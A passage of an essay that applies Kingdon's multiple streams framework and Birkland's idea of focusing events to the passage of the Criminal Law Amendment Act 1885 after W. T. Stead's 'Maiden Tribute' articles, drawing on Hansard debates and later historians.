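The idea of separate streams came from research on universities. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, called them "organized anarchies" because their members wanted inconsistent things, did not fully understand how the organisation worked, and drifted in and out of its decisions. In such a place, some people may start with an answer, such as a new computer, and look for a problem it could solve. The model had four streams: problems, solutions, participants, and choice opportunities, which are occasions when an organisation has to decide something. Cohen and colleagues compared each occasion to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at hand. The decision depends partly on what is in the can and how soon someone empties it.

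They simulated this process on a computer, with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. The group settled a choice once people had put in as much energy as all the problems attached to it required. In each period, each person worked only on the choice nearest to completion, and problems also moved to whichever available choice looked nearest. The group had 66 units of useful energy for the whole run. Under a light load the problems needed 22 units in total, but under a heavy load they needed all 66, so any wasted effort left something unsolved. A choice therefore needs more energy as more problems are attached to it. Similarly, Gladstone dropped the bill in 1884 partly because of the debating time its disputed clauses would need.

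Kingdon applied the model to a national government and reduced the streams to three: problems, policies and politics. His policy window roughly corresponds to the model's choice opportunity. The streams move at different speeds and mostly independently, so a workable proposal can go for years without interest from anyone in power.

### How a condition comes to count as a problem

Governments tolerate many bad conditions without treating them as problems. In Kingdon's account, a condition becomes a problem when people in or around government come to believe they should do something about it. *From policy theory to application*, by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes three ways a condition can come to their attention. An indicator may change, as when a housing affordability index gets worse. Officials may receive feedback on an existing programme, from a formal evaluation or from the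 civil servants who run it. Or a focusing event may occur, such as a flood or a financial crisis.

None of these is enough unless someone also persuades officials to see the condition as a public problem. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård introduced the term "problem broker" for such a person. Brokers compete because officials can attend to only a few problems at once. Herweg and colleagues argue that a condition is much more likely to get attention if it threatens a politician's re-election. Their example is Gerhard Schröder's first German government, which had promised to cut unemployment to a specific number but took up the issue only half a year before the next election.

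How people define a problem affects which proposals seem to fit it. After the school shooting at Columbine in 1999, politicians and journalists variously blamed easy access to guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting and a shortage of money for prevention programmes. Birkland (2019) recounts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that Congress eventually passed laws for harsher penalties and more spending on school security, both of which were within its powers. He also discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which people could also interpret in more than one way. The accident did no visible damage, and the industry presented it as evidence that its layers of backup systems worked.

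### How a proposal survives among specialists

Proposals develop more slowly than attention shifts. Kingdon described a "policy primeval soup" in which researchers, officials and interest groups put forward ideas, criticise them and recombine them over years. He called gradually getting people used to an idea "softening up". According to Herweg and colleagues, to survive, a proposal must be technically feasible, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost, and have some chance of being accepted by decision-makers. The policy stream is ready when at least one proposal meets all four criteria.

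A proposal usually has to exist before the event that makes it popular, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to work out options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, for example, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Birkland notes that the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. Congress did not wait to learn what had gone wrong, and the commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004.

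Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed a rival theory of policy change, doubt that softening up is always necessary. They argue that a radical idea can succeed quickly if its supporters take it to a committee, court or agency that has little commitment to the existing policy. Cairney and Jones think the two theories are compatible, since Baumgartner and Bryan Jones claim only that ideas succeed this way in some cases.

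### Who joins the streams

The political stream consists of the government and legislature, interest groups, and the national mood. Kingdon defined the mood as a large number of people in the country thinking along common lines, but it affects policy through politicians' perception of it, which can be wrong. In a study of German labour market reform, Zohlnhöfer used memoirs to show that key politicians had misjudged the mood. Kingdon considered opinion polls a weaker guide, though Herweg and colleagues accept them as a practical substitute now that politicians commission so many themselves.

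A window can open in the problem stream, when an indicator, event or feedback draws attention to something politicians consider relevant. It can also open in the political stream, when the government or legislature changes or the national mood shifts. Interest groups do not open windows in this account, because Kingdon found they mostly work to block or adapt proposals already under discussion.

Coupling means joining a problem, a proposal and the politics of the moment. The person who does it is a policy entrepreneur, who spends time, money or reputation to get a favoured proposal adopted. Ken Livingstone did this as mayor of London when he tied his re-election to the success of the congestion charge. Kingdon thought successful entrepreneurs needed persistence, good connections, a claim to be heard, and skill in negotiation. The persistent ones, he wrote, spend a lot of time giving talks,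 having lunch, drafting bills and testifying before committees.

Policy entrepreneurs have limited influence. Cairney and Jones quote Kingdon's comparison of them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who can be ready for it but cannot make it. The coupling itself is the least developed part of the theory, and Herweg and colleagues complain that many studies leave it unexplained. One Canadian study describes how daily physical activity became compulsory in Alberta's schools after a physician who believed in exercise became minister of learning, while schemes to get children walking to school made no progress. Its account of the coupling is little more than a statement that he used his power as minister.

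### Why windows close

A window may close because the problem seems to have been dealt with, or because advocates conclude that they are getting nowhere. A weak law can therefore close a window as well as a strong one if it makes the problem look solved. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners that draws on Kingdon, adds that a window may close because the crisis passes, an important official leaves, or people fail to settle on a single proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis think that most windows for major change close before anyone uses them.

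Anthony Downs had described the underlying rise and fall of attention in 1972, using the environment as his example. His issue-attention cycle has five stages. At first, a problem exists but the public takes little notice. A period of "alarmed discovery" follows, along with enthusiasm for solving the problem. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue ends in a "post-problem" stage with only occasional attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the pattern on US government organisations and found that their activity was highest during or immediately after the peak of public concern. Activity is a looser measure than legislation, but the result supports the common advice to move quickly.

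Downs's account also explains why opponents of a proposal may ask for delay. Birkland describes how, after a disaster, advocates try to attach an existing proposal to the problem while attention lasts, and opponents try to slow things down until the debate has turned to costs. Requests for delay can still be sincere. Hopwood may have wanted the inquiry he asked for on 30 July 1885, though the session had only two weeks left and an inquiry would almost certainly have outlasted it.

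Downs expected interest to fade once people saw the costs of solving the problem. Birkland agrees that attention fades but argues that an event can still lead to permanent changes, as the September 2001 attacks did in airport security worldwide. A law passed during a short policy window can matter for decades.

### Routine windows and decision windows

Regular events such as elections may open more policy windows than disasters and scandals do, although disasters and scandals are more memorable. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, used data on how often issues were mentioned in Canada over time to test how far agenda-setting follows a routine. Cairney and Jones summarise his result as confirming that windows following regular events are far more common than others, and that random openings seem rare. Other political scientists disputed his data and statistics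 the following year, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If he was broadly right, advocates can plan for many windows in advance.

Kingdon mainly tried to explain how a subject gets onto the agenda, which he defined as the list of subjects receiving attention. Many bills that attract attention are never enacted, so Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, added a second coupling process for decision-making. The agenda window is the opportunity to get officials working seriously on a proposal, and the decision window is the later opportunity to get it enacted.

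A proposal does not need a majority to get through the first window and onto the agenda, but it does need a minister or influential legislator who is willing to assemble one for the second. Herweg and colleagues call this person a political entrepreneur. The policy entrepreneur who developed the idea may have no official position, and usually has to hand it over to someone who does. Public alarm can help with the handover, but it does not settle who will vote for the bill or when.

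### The three streams in 1885

The events of 1885 fit the framework fairly well, and both windows are easy to date because Parliament records each stage of a bill.

| Stream | Before July 1885 | In July 1885 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Consular reports, Snagge's investigation in Belgium and the Lords inquiry | Stead's articles, then public meetings and petitions |
| Policies | The committee's recommendations and three versions of a bill | A bill that had passed the Lords and was awaiting second reading in the Commons |
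| Politics | A Liberal government busy with franchise reform, and many MPs with little interest in the subject | A Conservative government without a majority, and a general election later in the year |

Evidence had been accumulating in the problem stream since the 1870s. In the framework's terms, Snagge's count of 32 girls was an indicator, and the complaint that English law could not reach the traffickers was feedback on existing law. The Lords accepted in 1881 that there was a problem, but the Commons as a body had shown less interest.

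In the policy stream, the core of the bill met the criteria for survival. It was technically feasible, since lawyers had drafted it three times, and the Lords had repeatedly accepted its principle. It mainly required the government to find time in the Commons. The clauses on soliciting did much worse on values, because even supporters of the bill feared what the police would do with them. A minister who wanted the bill passed quickly had good reason to treat those clauses as separable, and Cross hinted at this on 9 July when he said that the bill might not pass in full.

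The change of government opened a political window by 23 June, when Salisbury took office, but nobody used it for this bill at first. The articles opened a problem window on 6 July. Stead had described the coupling he wanted in his notice two days earlier, which combined a wrong, a named bill and the new ministers' intentions in one appeal. He was both problem broker and policy entrepreneur, although other people had developed the proposal he promoted.

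The agenda window closed successfully on 9 July, when Cross announced that the government would give the bill priority. It had been open for three days counting from the first article, or 16 counting from Salisbury's acceptance of office. By Kingdon's definition, however, the bill was already on Parliament's agenda, since members had debated it for several hours in May. In July it moved higher on that agenda, where it had been, with interruptions, since 1883.

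Cross then became the political entrepreneur. The decision window ran from 9 July until the session ended on 14 August. Its closing date was more predictable than its opening, because ministers were trying to finish the year's financial business and go home. The Commons worked on the bill on only six days in that period. Cross accepted 16 as the age of consent and gave way on children's evidence, as the framework would lead us to expect of someone building a majority. He also spoke of what the public expected. Herweg and colleagues recommend this sort of direct evidence for showing how a politician perceived the national mood.

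Labouchere's unrelated clause seems to fit Cohen, March and Olsen's older garbage can model better than Kingdon's version of the theory. Labouchere attached the clause to a bill that was about to pass, whereas Kingdon emphasises proposals that specialists have spent years building support for.

The change of government and the articles came within a fortnight of each other, so either could have mattered more. Sorting the facts into streams does not show how much each window contributed, because the framework provides no weights for comparing them.

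### Does an exposé count as a focusing event?

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 so that he could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition in full. Under it, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm is or could be concentrated on a particular area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can know how much attention an event will attract until afterwards.

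In his 2019 paper, Birkland narrowed the definition of a focusing event further. He proposed dropping symbols and personal experiences because they do not happen at an easily definable time and place. He also described a focusing event as unexpected and outside the main actors' control, so that none of them can gain an advantage by planning it. A protest march does not meet this condition. The Maiden Tribute series may meet it, depending on whether the "event" is the publication or the trade it revealed.

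| Criterion | Publication of the articles | The trade they revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, apart from two days' notice | No, it had gone on for years |
| Relatively rare | Yes | No |
| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | Yes, it revealed harm | Yes |
| Concentrated on an area or community | Yes, poor girls in London | Yes |
| Known to officials and the public together | Yes | No, the Lords had taken evidence in 1881 and 1882 |
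| Outside the control of the main actors | No, Stead chose the date | No, the traffickers and brothel-keepers ran it |

The publication of the "Maiden Tribute" series meets Birkland's 1997 definition of a focusing event if a newspaper's appearance counts as an event that reveals harm. It does not meet his current, stricter definition because Stead planned it to influence a particular bill, although it affected attention much as a focusing event does. The trade that the series exposed was a continuing condition and meets neither definition. The May 2024 disclosure about OpenAI's agreements with departing employees is similarly hard to classify, since the news broke suddenly but the agreements were already in place.

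Kingdon's category of the powerful symbol fits better. He thought such symbols catch on because they capture something that people already sense "in a vaguer, more diffuse way". His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medical technology. Many of Stead's readers had probably heard something about the trade in girls, and petitions to Parliament before 1885 show that some had already asked for a law.

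A condition that fails Birkland's test can still dominate politics. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues found that COVID-19 did not meet the test's classic definition, because the pandemic was neither sudden nor unexpected to experts and affected far more than one area. The pandemic still had a profound effect on the attention of Congress and the US media. DeLeo and colleagues also point out that when indicators accumulate very fast, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the effect can be much like that of a disaster. An exposé may work the same way, by presenting years of evidence to the public within a week.

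The distinction still matters for comparing 1885 with other cases. After a sudden disaster, officials can blame chance and act without admitting neglect. That excuse is weak after an exposé of something a parliamentary committee has already investigated. Officials may act faster because they are embarrassed, or they may attack the publisher instead. Findings about earthquakes and plane crashes may therefore be a poor guide to what follows an exposé.

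Research by Kristin O'Donovan, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues cite, suggests that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. Kingdon likewise thought that a focusing event needed an "accompaniment" in ideas or worries that people already had. The Maiden Tribute had an unusually complete accompaniment, with an official inquiry, a campaign and a bill already in place.

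### Criticisms and replies

After a bill passes, a researcher can nearly always find a recognised problem, an available proposal and someone who pushed for it, and after a bill fails, at least one of these will seem to have been missing. Paul Sabatier, another theorist of the policy process, complained in 2007 that the framework was hard to falsify because it lacked explicit hypotheses and its concepts were too fluid. Cairney and Zahariadis warned of windows becoming a "deus ex machina in ex-post argumentation", a device an author adds afterwards to make the story work.

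Sources define a policy window in two different ways. In *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a college textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, a window opens only when the three streams unite. In Herweg and colleagues' account, the window opens first, in the problem or political stream, and an entrepreneur may or may not then join the streams. Only the second definition allows for a window that nobody uses. Under the first, it would be circular to explain a law by the window through which it passed.

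Literature reviews suggest that most authors have not tried to test the theory. A team led by Michael Jones found 1,933 works since 2000 that cited it, but only 311 that applied it seriously. Of those 311, 88% were qualitative, 34% discussed all five of the theory's main concepts, and 39 stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones then read 41 studies, most of them from a list that Zahariadis had chosen to show the theory at its best, and found three that tested hypotheses. One of the three, on preventing violence in Texas schools, found that the problem and policy streams were not separate there because the same people worked in both.

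DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis updated the count in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. They found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the relevant works, of which 334 applied the framework. The share of serious applications fell from about 16% to 10%, but the difference may not mean much because the two teams did not use exactly the same method. The number of applications a year rose from 19 to 59 over the period, so the criticisms have not discouraged many people from using the framework.

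Defenders accept much of this and have tried to make the theory testable. Herweg and colleagues state its core hypothesis as follows: agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. They specify what a researcher must observe for each part, such as a named legislator who is willing to build a majority. Because the hypothesis is about likelihood, no single case can refute it. A fair test needs cases in which a window opened and nothing happened, and Herweg and colleagues admit that few studies include any. Zahariadis's study of the privatisation of British Rail does include such cases. It examined four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992, before the government privatised the railway in 1993.

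The framework's American origin has limited its use less than one might expect. By 2022 researchers had applied it to at least 66 countries, and the applications from 2014 to 2022 covered Europe more often than North America. But this spread shows only that people find the vocabulary convenient. A study of China found that technical infeasibility could contribute to a policy change, which almost reverses one of Kingdon's criteria for a proposal's survival. The framework also needs some adjustment for parliamentary systems, where the government often controls both the timetable and the votes. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer redefined the main concepts for these systems and derived separate hypotheses for agenda-setting and decisions. Salisbury's government fits even their version awkwardly, because it controlled the timetable but had no majority.

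The earlier history of the 1885 bill provides the kind of comparison that defenders ask for. A proposal was available from 1883, and people in and out of Parliament were working for it. The Jeffries trial in May 1885 opened no problem window, because the guilty plea kept the evidence out of public view. A political window opened in late June, but the bill moved only in July, when both windows were open and Stead was promoting it. That sequence fits the core hypothesis, but it is one bill in one country, and its events were sorted into streams only after the outcome was known.

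## Did the exposé cause the law to pass?

Whether Stead's articles caused the law to pass depends on what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe that, but the usual explanations for the bill's success make different predictions about when ministers would act and who would press them to. The records of July 1885 are detailed enough to check several of these predictions.

### Was the government about to drop the bill?

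The claim that ministers meant to abandon the bill comes largely from Stead, who made it in the notice advertising his articles. It suited him to present the bill as close to failure, so the claim needs support from someone with less at stake.

Some support comes from a statement that Hicks-Beach made to the Commons on Tuesday 7 July about the government's plans for the rest of the session. The Spectator's summary of it that Saturday does not mention the Criminal Law Amendment Bill. Hicks-Beach asked the House to give government business priority on Tuesdays and Wednesdays as well as Mondays and Thursdays, so that ministers could wind up the session and leave time to prepare for a dissolution in November. Ministers would use most of the extra time for spending and taxation. They also wished to proceed with bills on a federal council for Australasia, a loan for India, Irish labourers, returning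 officers at elections, and magistrates' courts. They would be glad to help the bill for a Scottish Secretary, and hoped to pass a measure on land purchase in Ireland.

The request for extra days made this omission more serious because it would leave ordinary MPs even less time to bring a bill forward themselves. The bill's survival would then depend almost entirely on ministers.

However, The Spectator printed only a summary, and the list was not final. It also left out the Medical Relief Bill, yet a week later ministers were trying to fit that bill in directly after the spending votes. The omission suggests that ministers had not made the Criminal Law Amendment Bill a priority by 7 July, but it does not show that they had decided to drop it. Even without such a decision, the bill could still fail by running out of time.

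Cross also spoke about the articles on 7 July, in reply to the MP who asked about prosecuting the paper. He had taken advice and told the House that publishing obscene writing was an offence, but a jury would have to decide whether any particular writing was obscene. His answer in Hansard does not mention the bill, though nobody had asked him about it. In the same exchange, an Irish member said the paper had raised its trade price by 25 per cent that day because of high demand.

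Stead's third article came out on Wednesday 8 July, and on Thursday Cross announced that the government had adopted the bill. According to Hansard, the bill had its second reading on the same day as the Australasian bill, although only the Australasian bill had been on Tuesday's list. Between Tuesday and Thursday the government, the election date and the text of the bill did not change, but the outcry grew daily.

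These two days are the best evidence that the articles mattered. The main objection is that the ministers had been in office for only a fortnight and may have been working through the bills they inherited, and happened to reach this one in the week Stead published.

### What MPs said about the cause

By 30 July MPs were arguing about why they were considering the bill. Hopwood told its supporters that they would have done nothing without the newspaper's "sensational and inflammatory stories". Harcourt replied that the bill was not a product of panic, because it was already three years old and went back to an inquiry he had ordered. Cavendish Bentinck gave this "the most absolute contradiction" and doubted that the House would have been so full without the articles. According to Hansard, a later speaker said the new government had intended to pass the bill since taking office.

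All of them had reasons to say what they did. Opponents could discredit the bill by calling it the result of a panic, while its supporters wanted the House to see it as the product of long deliberation. Bentinck's evidence is somewhat better than Hopwood's, because Bentinck said he did not object to the bill itself and wanted women and girls to have proper protection.

Harcourt showed that the bill was older than the articles, and the Spectator thought he had answered the charge of haste. But Bentinck had asked why the Commons had time for the bill now. Harcourt's good intentions had not been enough in 1884, when Gladstone dropped it. Hansard lists it among the bills withdrawn that day, along with much bigger measures, including one to reform the government of London. Granville's later claim that the Liberals would have carried the bill in 1885 has the same weakness, as does the claim that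 the Conservatives had always meant to pass it.

Of the ministers, Cross came closest to admitting that public opinion had moved the government. He told the House on 30 July that the question had "stirred England from one end to the other", and that members who opposed going into committee would have to answer to their constituents. At least one member jeered. Cross did not say what had stirred the country, and campaigners had been sending petitions for years before Stead's exposé. But no minister had used public feeling to warn the bill's opponents until July 1885.

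MPs also behaved differently after the articles. In May the second reading debate had nearly ended because fewer than 40 members were present. In July members from both sides of the House asked ministers about the timing of the committee stage on at least five days between the 13th and the 24th. J. G. Talbot, a Conservative, spoke of the "great interest" that a large number of members took in the bill. On 24 July Harcourt pressed for an early day, noting that the House had made unusually good progress with the spending votes for the time of year. Hicks-Beach still found it "extremely difficult" to fix one, according to Hansard. The contrast with May is a little misleading, since that debate took place just before the Whitsun holiday, when many members had probably left, but the repeated questions in July are harder to explain without the articles.

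### A prime minister who knew the evidence

Salisbury had sat on the Lords committee and heard its witnesses. If his arrival in office saved the bill, we would expect ministers to have adopted it before the articles appeared, or at least to have included it in their first plans. As far as the public record shows, they did neither.

Gladstone withdrew the Criminal Law Amendment Bill and a bill on Irish land purchase on the same day in July 1884. Salisbury's government introduced a new land purchase bill, which became law on 14 August 1885, the same day as the Criminal Law Amendment Bill that Stead had championed. So a change of government could revive legislation that had been dropped, without a newspaper exposé. But ministers announced their interest in Irish land at the start, whereas they first announced their support for the Criminal Law Amendment Bill after three of Stead's four articles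 had appeared.

The bill's most active supporters were also outside the governing party. Steven Spencer's History of Parliament account names five Liberals: Morley, Broadhurst, Smith, Stuart and James Stansfeld, a veteran of the campaign against the Contagious Diseases Acts. Most of the MPs who campaigned for the bill were Nonconformists, Protestants outside the Church of England.

Salisbury already knew that the trade existed and had voted for an age of consent of 16, so he could adopt the bill without reversing his position. This probably made it easier for the government to give way. A prime minister who thought the subject improper might have let the session end without passing the bill, despite the outcry.

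### The coming election

A general election was due in the autumn, and Gladstone's franchise reform had given many more working men the vote. Stead's articles described rich men exploiting the daughters of the poor. Bentinck called the bill an "electioneering cry" and accused its promoters of turning the lower classes against those above them. Warton similarly blamed "ill-conditioned Democrats and Salvationist sentimentalists". Together with Cross's remark about constituents, these speeches suggest that many members had the new voters in mind.

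The coming election was probably not enough to save the bill, since it had not helped in the spring. Politicians had known for months that they would soon face a larger electorate, but neither party had hurried the bill along. On 7 July Hicks-Beach gave the November dissolution as his reason for keeping the session short, and a short session made the bill less likely to pass.

The election mattered more once the articles had appeared. An MP who obstructed the bill in July 1885 would have to explain himself to voters within months, and public meetings all over the country were demanding stricter laws. The same articles might have had less effect in 1881, when the next election was years away.

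### The campaigners

The long campaign against the trade explains why there was a bill for Stead to rescue, and much of why he took up the subject. In 1885, while Stead was awaiting trial, Benjamin Waugh, a campaigner against cruelty to children, published an admiring short biography, *William T. Stead*. It prints what Stead wrote in August 1880, when he was still editing a newspaper in Darlington. Stead had just read an issue of *The Shield*, the journal of the movement against the Contagious Diseases Acts, and a memorial to the Foreign Office about English girls in Brussels. Reading them revived his sense that he had to write an "Uncle Tom's Cabin" on the subject, after Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel against American slavery. He added that he would have to be in a great city to do it.

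By the time Benjamin Scott came to ask Stead for help in May 1885, Stead had followed the movement's work for years. Without the campaigners there would probably have been no articles, and their experience was useful when the public meetings began. Warton complained that the meetings passed "cut-and-dried" resolutions whose movers did not understand them, but experienced organisers would also be expected to prepare resolutions in advance.

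The campaign, which had been running since the 1870s, gives reason to expect success eventually, but does not explain why the breakthrough came in the second week of July. It also makes it harder to judge what would have happened without the exposé, because the campaigners would still have been there if Stead had refused to help them. They had already turned to him after their hopes for the Jeffries trial collapsed, and might have found another way to put pressure on Parliament. But Parliament rose on 14 August, so they would have needed to find it quickly to save the bill that year.

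### Fear of being named

Spencer writes that the bill's chances also improved because of allegations that Stead's revelations would embarrass some MPs personally. Josephine Butler said that there were "guilty men on the Treasury bench", where ministers sit in the Commons, and that they were beginning to be "most uneasy".

Fear of exposure explains the timing as well as public pressure does, since either would make ministers act within days of the first article. To tell the two apart, a historian would need a letter or diary in which a minister admitted he was afraid of exposure, or evidence that nervous members were unusually eager for the bill. Butler's remark is neither, since she was a committed campaigner describing what she believed other people felt.

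The evidence in the debates about members who felt accused suggests the opposite. Warton told the House on 30 July that the *Pall Mall Gazette* had slandered him, and he attacked both the paper and the bill at length. He also said that the paper had accused an unnamed cabinet minister of visiting a particular house, and that this could not mean anyone in the present cabinet because the article dated from before the Conservatives took office. He was trying to protect his own party, but if he was right, the accused minister had already left office. Stead wrote years later that he had wanted to get a new law passed and so had no need to name individuals, though some members may well have worried anyway.

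Another fear, of seeming to care less than the public did, is much better documented. Ackers's speech on 9 July shows that members could have this fear without having anything to hide.

### How writers have divided the credit

Waugh gave Stead nearly all the credit for the Act. He wrote that without Stead's position at the *Pall Mall Gazette* the ruin of poor girls "must have gone on", and spoke of the safeguards that Stead had "created". Waugh was defending a friend who faced prison, and had little reason to dwell on the Lords committee or the bills of 1883 and 1884. After Stead died on the *Titanic* in April 1912, campaigners for a new Criminal Law Amendment Bill used the same story, arguing that its passage would be a fitting memorial to the man mainly responsible for the Act of 1885.

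Modern historians give more weight to the people around Stead. Judith Walkowitz, a historian of Victorian prostitution, argued in 1982 that the public furore had forced the Act through, but she also stressed the role of Butler and other reformers in bringing Stead into the campaign. Spencer treats the articles as one episode in the social purity movement's campaign. The emphasis depends partly on the subject of the book. Raymond Schults's 1972 study is about Stead's editorship, and Gretchen Soderlund's 2013 study is about journalism and trafficking scandals, so the articles are naturally more prominent in both than they would be in a history of the purity movement.

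Waugh's claim that Stead rescued the bill and Spencer's account of a long campaign can both be true. The campaigners supplied the proposal and approached Stead, and Stead made it hard for ministers to neglect the bill. Waugh is wrong to write as if there had been no earlier campaign.

### Whether the bill passed, when, and in what form

The evidence is strongest on timing. The articles very probably explain why the bill became law in the summer of 1885. Ministers had shown no public sign of taking it up before the articles appeared, but they adopted it three days after the first one. They kept their promise even though the spending votes delayed them for three weeks. Without the outcry, Cross might still have brought the bill forward at the end of July, when the financial business was nearly finished. But the House would then have had only about two weeks to pass the second reading and the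 committee stage, and opponents would have had much less reason to fear public anger if they talked the bill out.

Even without Stead, some version of the bill would probably have become law eventually, because most of the MPs who spoke in May had supported it and the Lords had passed it three times. But the delay could have been long, especially if Lord Balfour had carried out his threat to oppose the bill in the Lords. In 1886 Gladstone's plan for Irish Home Rule split the Liberals and led to a second general election within eight months. Parliament still found time that year to repeal the Contagious Diseases Acts, although a repeal needed far less debate than a long criminal bill.

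The articles had a mixed effect on the law's contents. The Lords committee had already recommended 16 as the age of consent before Stead's campaign. But public meetings demanding 18 or 21 made 16 look like a compromise, which probably made it easier for Cross to accept. MPs also looked for ways to strengthen the bill as soon as it had passed its second reading. On 10 July, according to Hansard, Albert Grey asked Cross whether the government would add any amendments needed to bring to justice the people responsible for the "abominations" the paper described.

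It is harder to tell whether the articles led to the new clause on children's evidence. The outcry may have helped keep the question under discussion after the first vote, but Cross gave the Scottish example as his reason for accepting the clause. Labouchere's clause on sexual acts between men depended on the articles only indirectly. The articles were not about such acts, but without them there would probably have been no Criminal Law Amendment Bill before the House in August for him to amend.

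## What did the hurried law contain, and what did it do?

The Act was stricter than the bill the Lords had passed in May, although it gave the police less power over women in the street. The Commons made the changes below between 30 July and 7 August. The sources are the Hansard debates and UK Parliament's text of the Act.

| Subject | Bill before the Commons amended it | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 15 | 16 |
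| Soliciting in the street | Clause 9, which relied on police evidence | Nothing |
| Search for a girl held for sex | Ministers had removed the search clause | A magistrate could issue a warrant, and a parent could go with the police |
| First offence of brothel-keeping | Up to two months in prison | Up to three months |
| Landlords who let premises as brothels | Not covered | Liable if they knew of the use, or were wilfully a party to its continuing |
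| Proof of procuring | One witness could be enough | Other evidence had to implicate the accused |
| Unsworn evidence of young children | Not admitted | Admitted in cases about girls under 13, if other evidence supported it |
| Time limit for cases about girls of 13 to 15 | None | Three months |
| Sexual acts between men | Nothing | Up to two years in prison |

Both sides had agreed in committee to drop clause 9 without a vote, and Cross treated this as a bargain. On 6 August Samuel Smith proposed punishing men who persistently accosted women. Cross replied that the "Street Clauses" were outside the bill and that reopening them would break faith with members who were no longer in the House. Harcourt thought the state of the streets was disgraceful and was sorry to lose the clause, but according to Hansard he would not risk the rest of the bill for it.

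The section on procuring dealt with the complaint that had started the Lords inquiry in 1881, that English law could not be used to prosecute people who took girls to Belgian brothels. It made procuring a woman or girl of any age to leave the country for a brothel abroad, or trying to, an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The draft had applied only if the procurer intended her for prostitution. Warton, who had opposed the whole bill, got that condition removed, arguing that no right-minded Englishman would let a woman be taken away even to work as a brothel's servant.

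The age of consent had two levels. Sex with a girl under 13 was a felony, and a judge could impose penal servitude for life. If the girl was 13, 14 or 15, the maximum was two years, and the accused could use reasonable belief about her age as a defence.

Some members wanted to punish the girl as well. Alexander Staveley Hill, a Conservative barrister, proposed that if a jury found she had consented, the judge should send her to a reformatory for up to two years. Cross asked what crime she had committed. Another member pointed out that she would lose her liberty without a trial, and a third said that parents would never prosecute if they might lose their child as a result. The House rejected the proposal, which would probably have made the new age limit useless.

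### Clauses written on the floor of the House

The late changes that look soundest are those where someone had checked how a similar rule worked. Cross, for example, had looked at Scotland's practice before he accepted children's evidence. Scottish law also required supporting evidence in cases like procuring, as did English law on paternity claims. Smith proposed letting courts use a child's written statement at the trial in case she had forgotten the facts by then. Members objected that the accused could not cross-examine a written statement, and they voted the proposal down.

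The three-month time limit received much less discussion, which takes up only a few lines in Hansard. Lyulph Stanley, a Liberal, proposed it, the government accepted it at once, and one member said he saw no reason to depart from the ordinary law. A time limit protects men from stale accusations, but this one could expire before anyone reported the offence, since a girl might tell nobody for months or her family might find out only when she was visibly pregnant. Later that night, according to Hansard, Stanley complained about a different bill, saying that ministers should not keep contested measures going with "such a thin House".

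Another added clause declared that a man committed rape if he got a married woman's consent by impersonating her husband, a point on which courts had been unsure. One member protested against this "clumsy and haphazard mode of reforming the law". Only 83 members had voted in the division just before it, and 93 voted in the next. His criticism of the method was fair, since the clause ended up in a section whose heading referred to girls under 13. But the clause was narrow and clear, and it is hard to see what a longer debate would have changed.

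The custody clause had a good purpose but said little about how to carry it out. Labouchere wanted courts to be able to take a girl under 16 away from a parent who had encouraged her prostitution, and to appoint a guardian. He told the House that one lawyer had drafted the clause, and that a second had called the first a fool and written another. Hopwood complained that it laid down no procedure. Harcourt asked what would happen if the guardian died the next week. Sir Henry James, the former Attorney General, added words that let the court change the guardian, but admitted that he had little faith in clauses "drawn up in this hurried manner". His successor, Sir Richard Webster, called the clause impracticable and a mistake, but according to Hansard he did not force a vote.

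The Act also punished brothel-keeping without defining a brothel. One member proposed defining it as any house, or part of a house, that someone kept and used for prostitution. The Solicitor General thought this might cover a room where a lady was staying for a while, and preferred to rely on the common sense of judges and juries. Members had asked several times that evening whether a woman who lived alone and received men was keeping a brothel, but never got a clear answer.

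### Labouchere's clause on "gross indecency"

Labouchere proposed the ban on sexual acts between men as a new clause late on 6 August. It was not in the text that came from the Lords in May or the one that left the Commons committee on 3 August, though some summaries treat it as part of the original bill. The clause punished any man who committed an act of "gross indecency" with another man, "in public or private", with up to one year in prison.

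Before Labouchere could read out his clause, Warton asked on a point of order whether a clause about a totally different class of offence was within the scope of the bill. The Speaker ruled that the House could add anything it liked at this stage. Labouchere said he need not discuss the clause at length because he understood that the government would accept it. Hopwood made a remark about the existing law but did not oppose the change. James proposed raising the maximum sentence from one year to two, and Labouchere had no objection. Hansard records that the House agreed without a vote. The exchange took about four minutes. In 1888 the Commons changed its rules to stop members adding irrelevant clauses at this stage.

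LGBT History UK says that only a handful of MPs were present when Labouchere's clause passed. That is doubtful, because 140 had voted on a clause about brothels earlier in the same sitting. Some had probably gone home by then, but nobody counted the MPs present.

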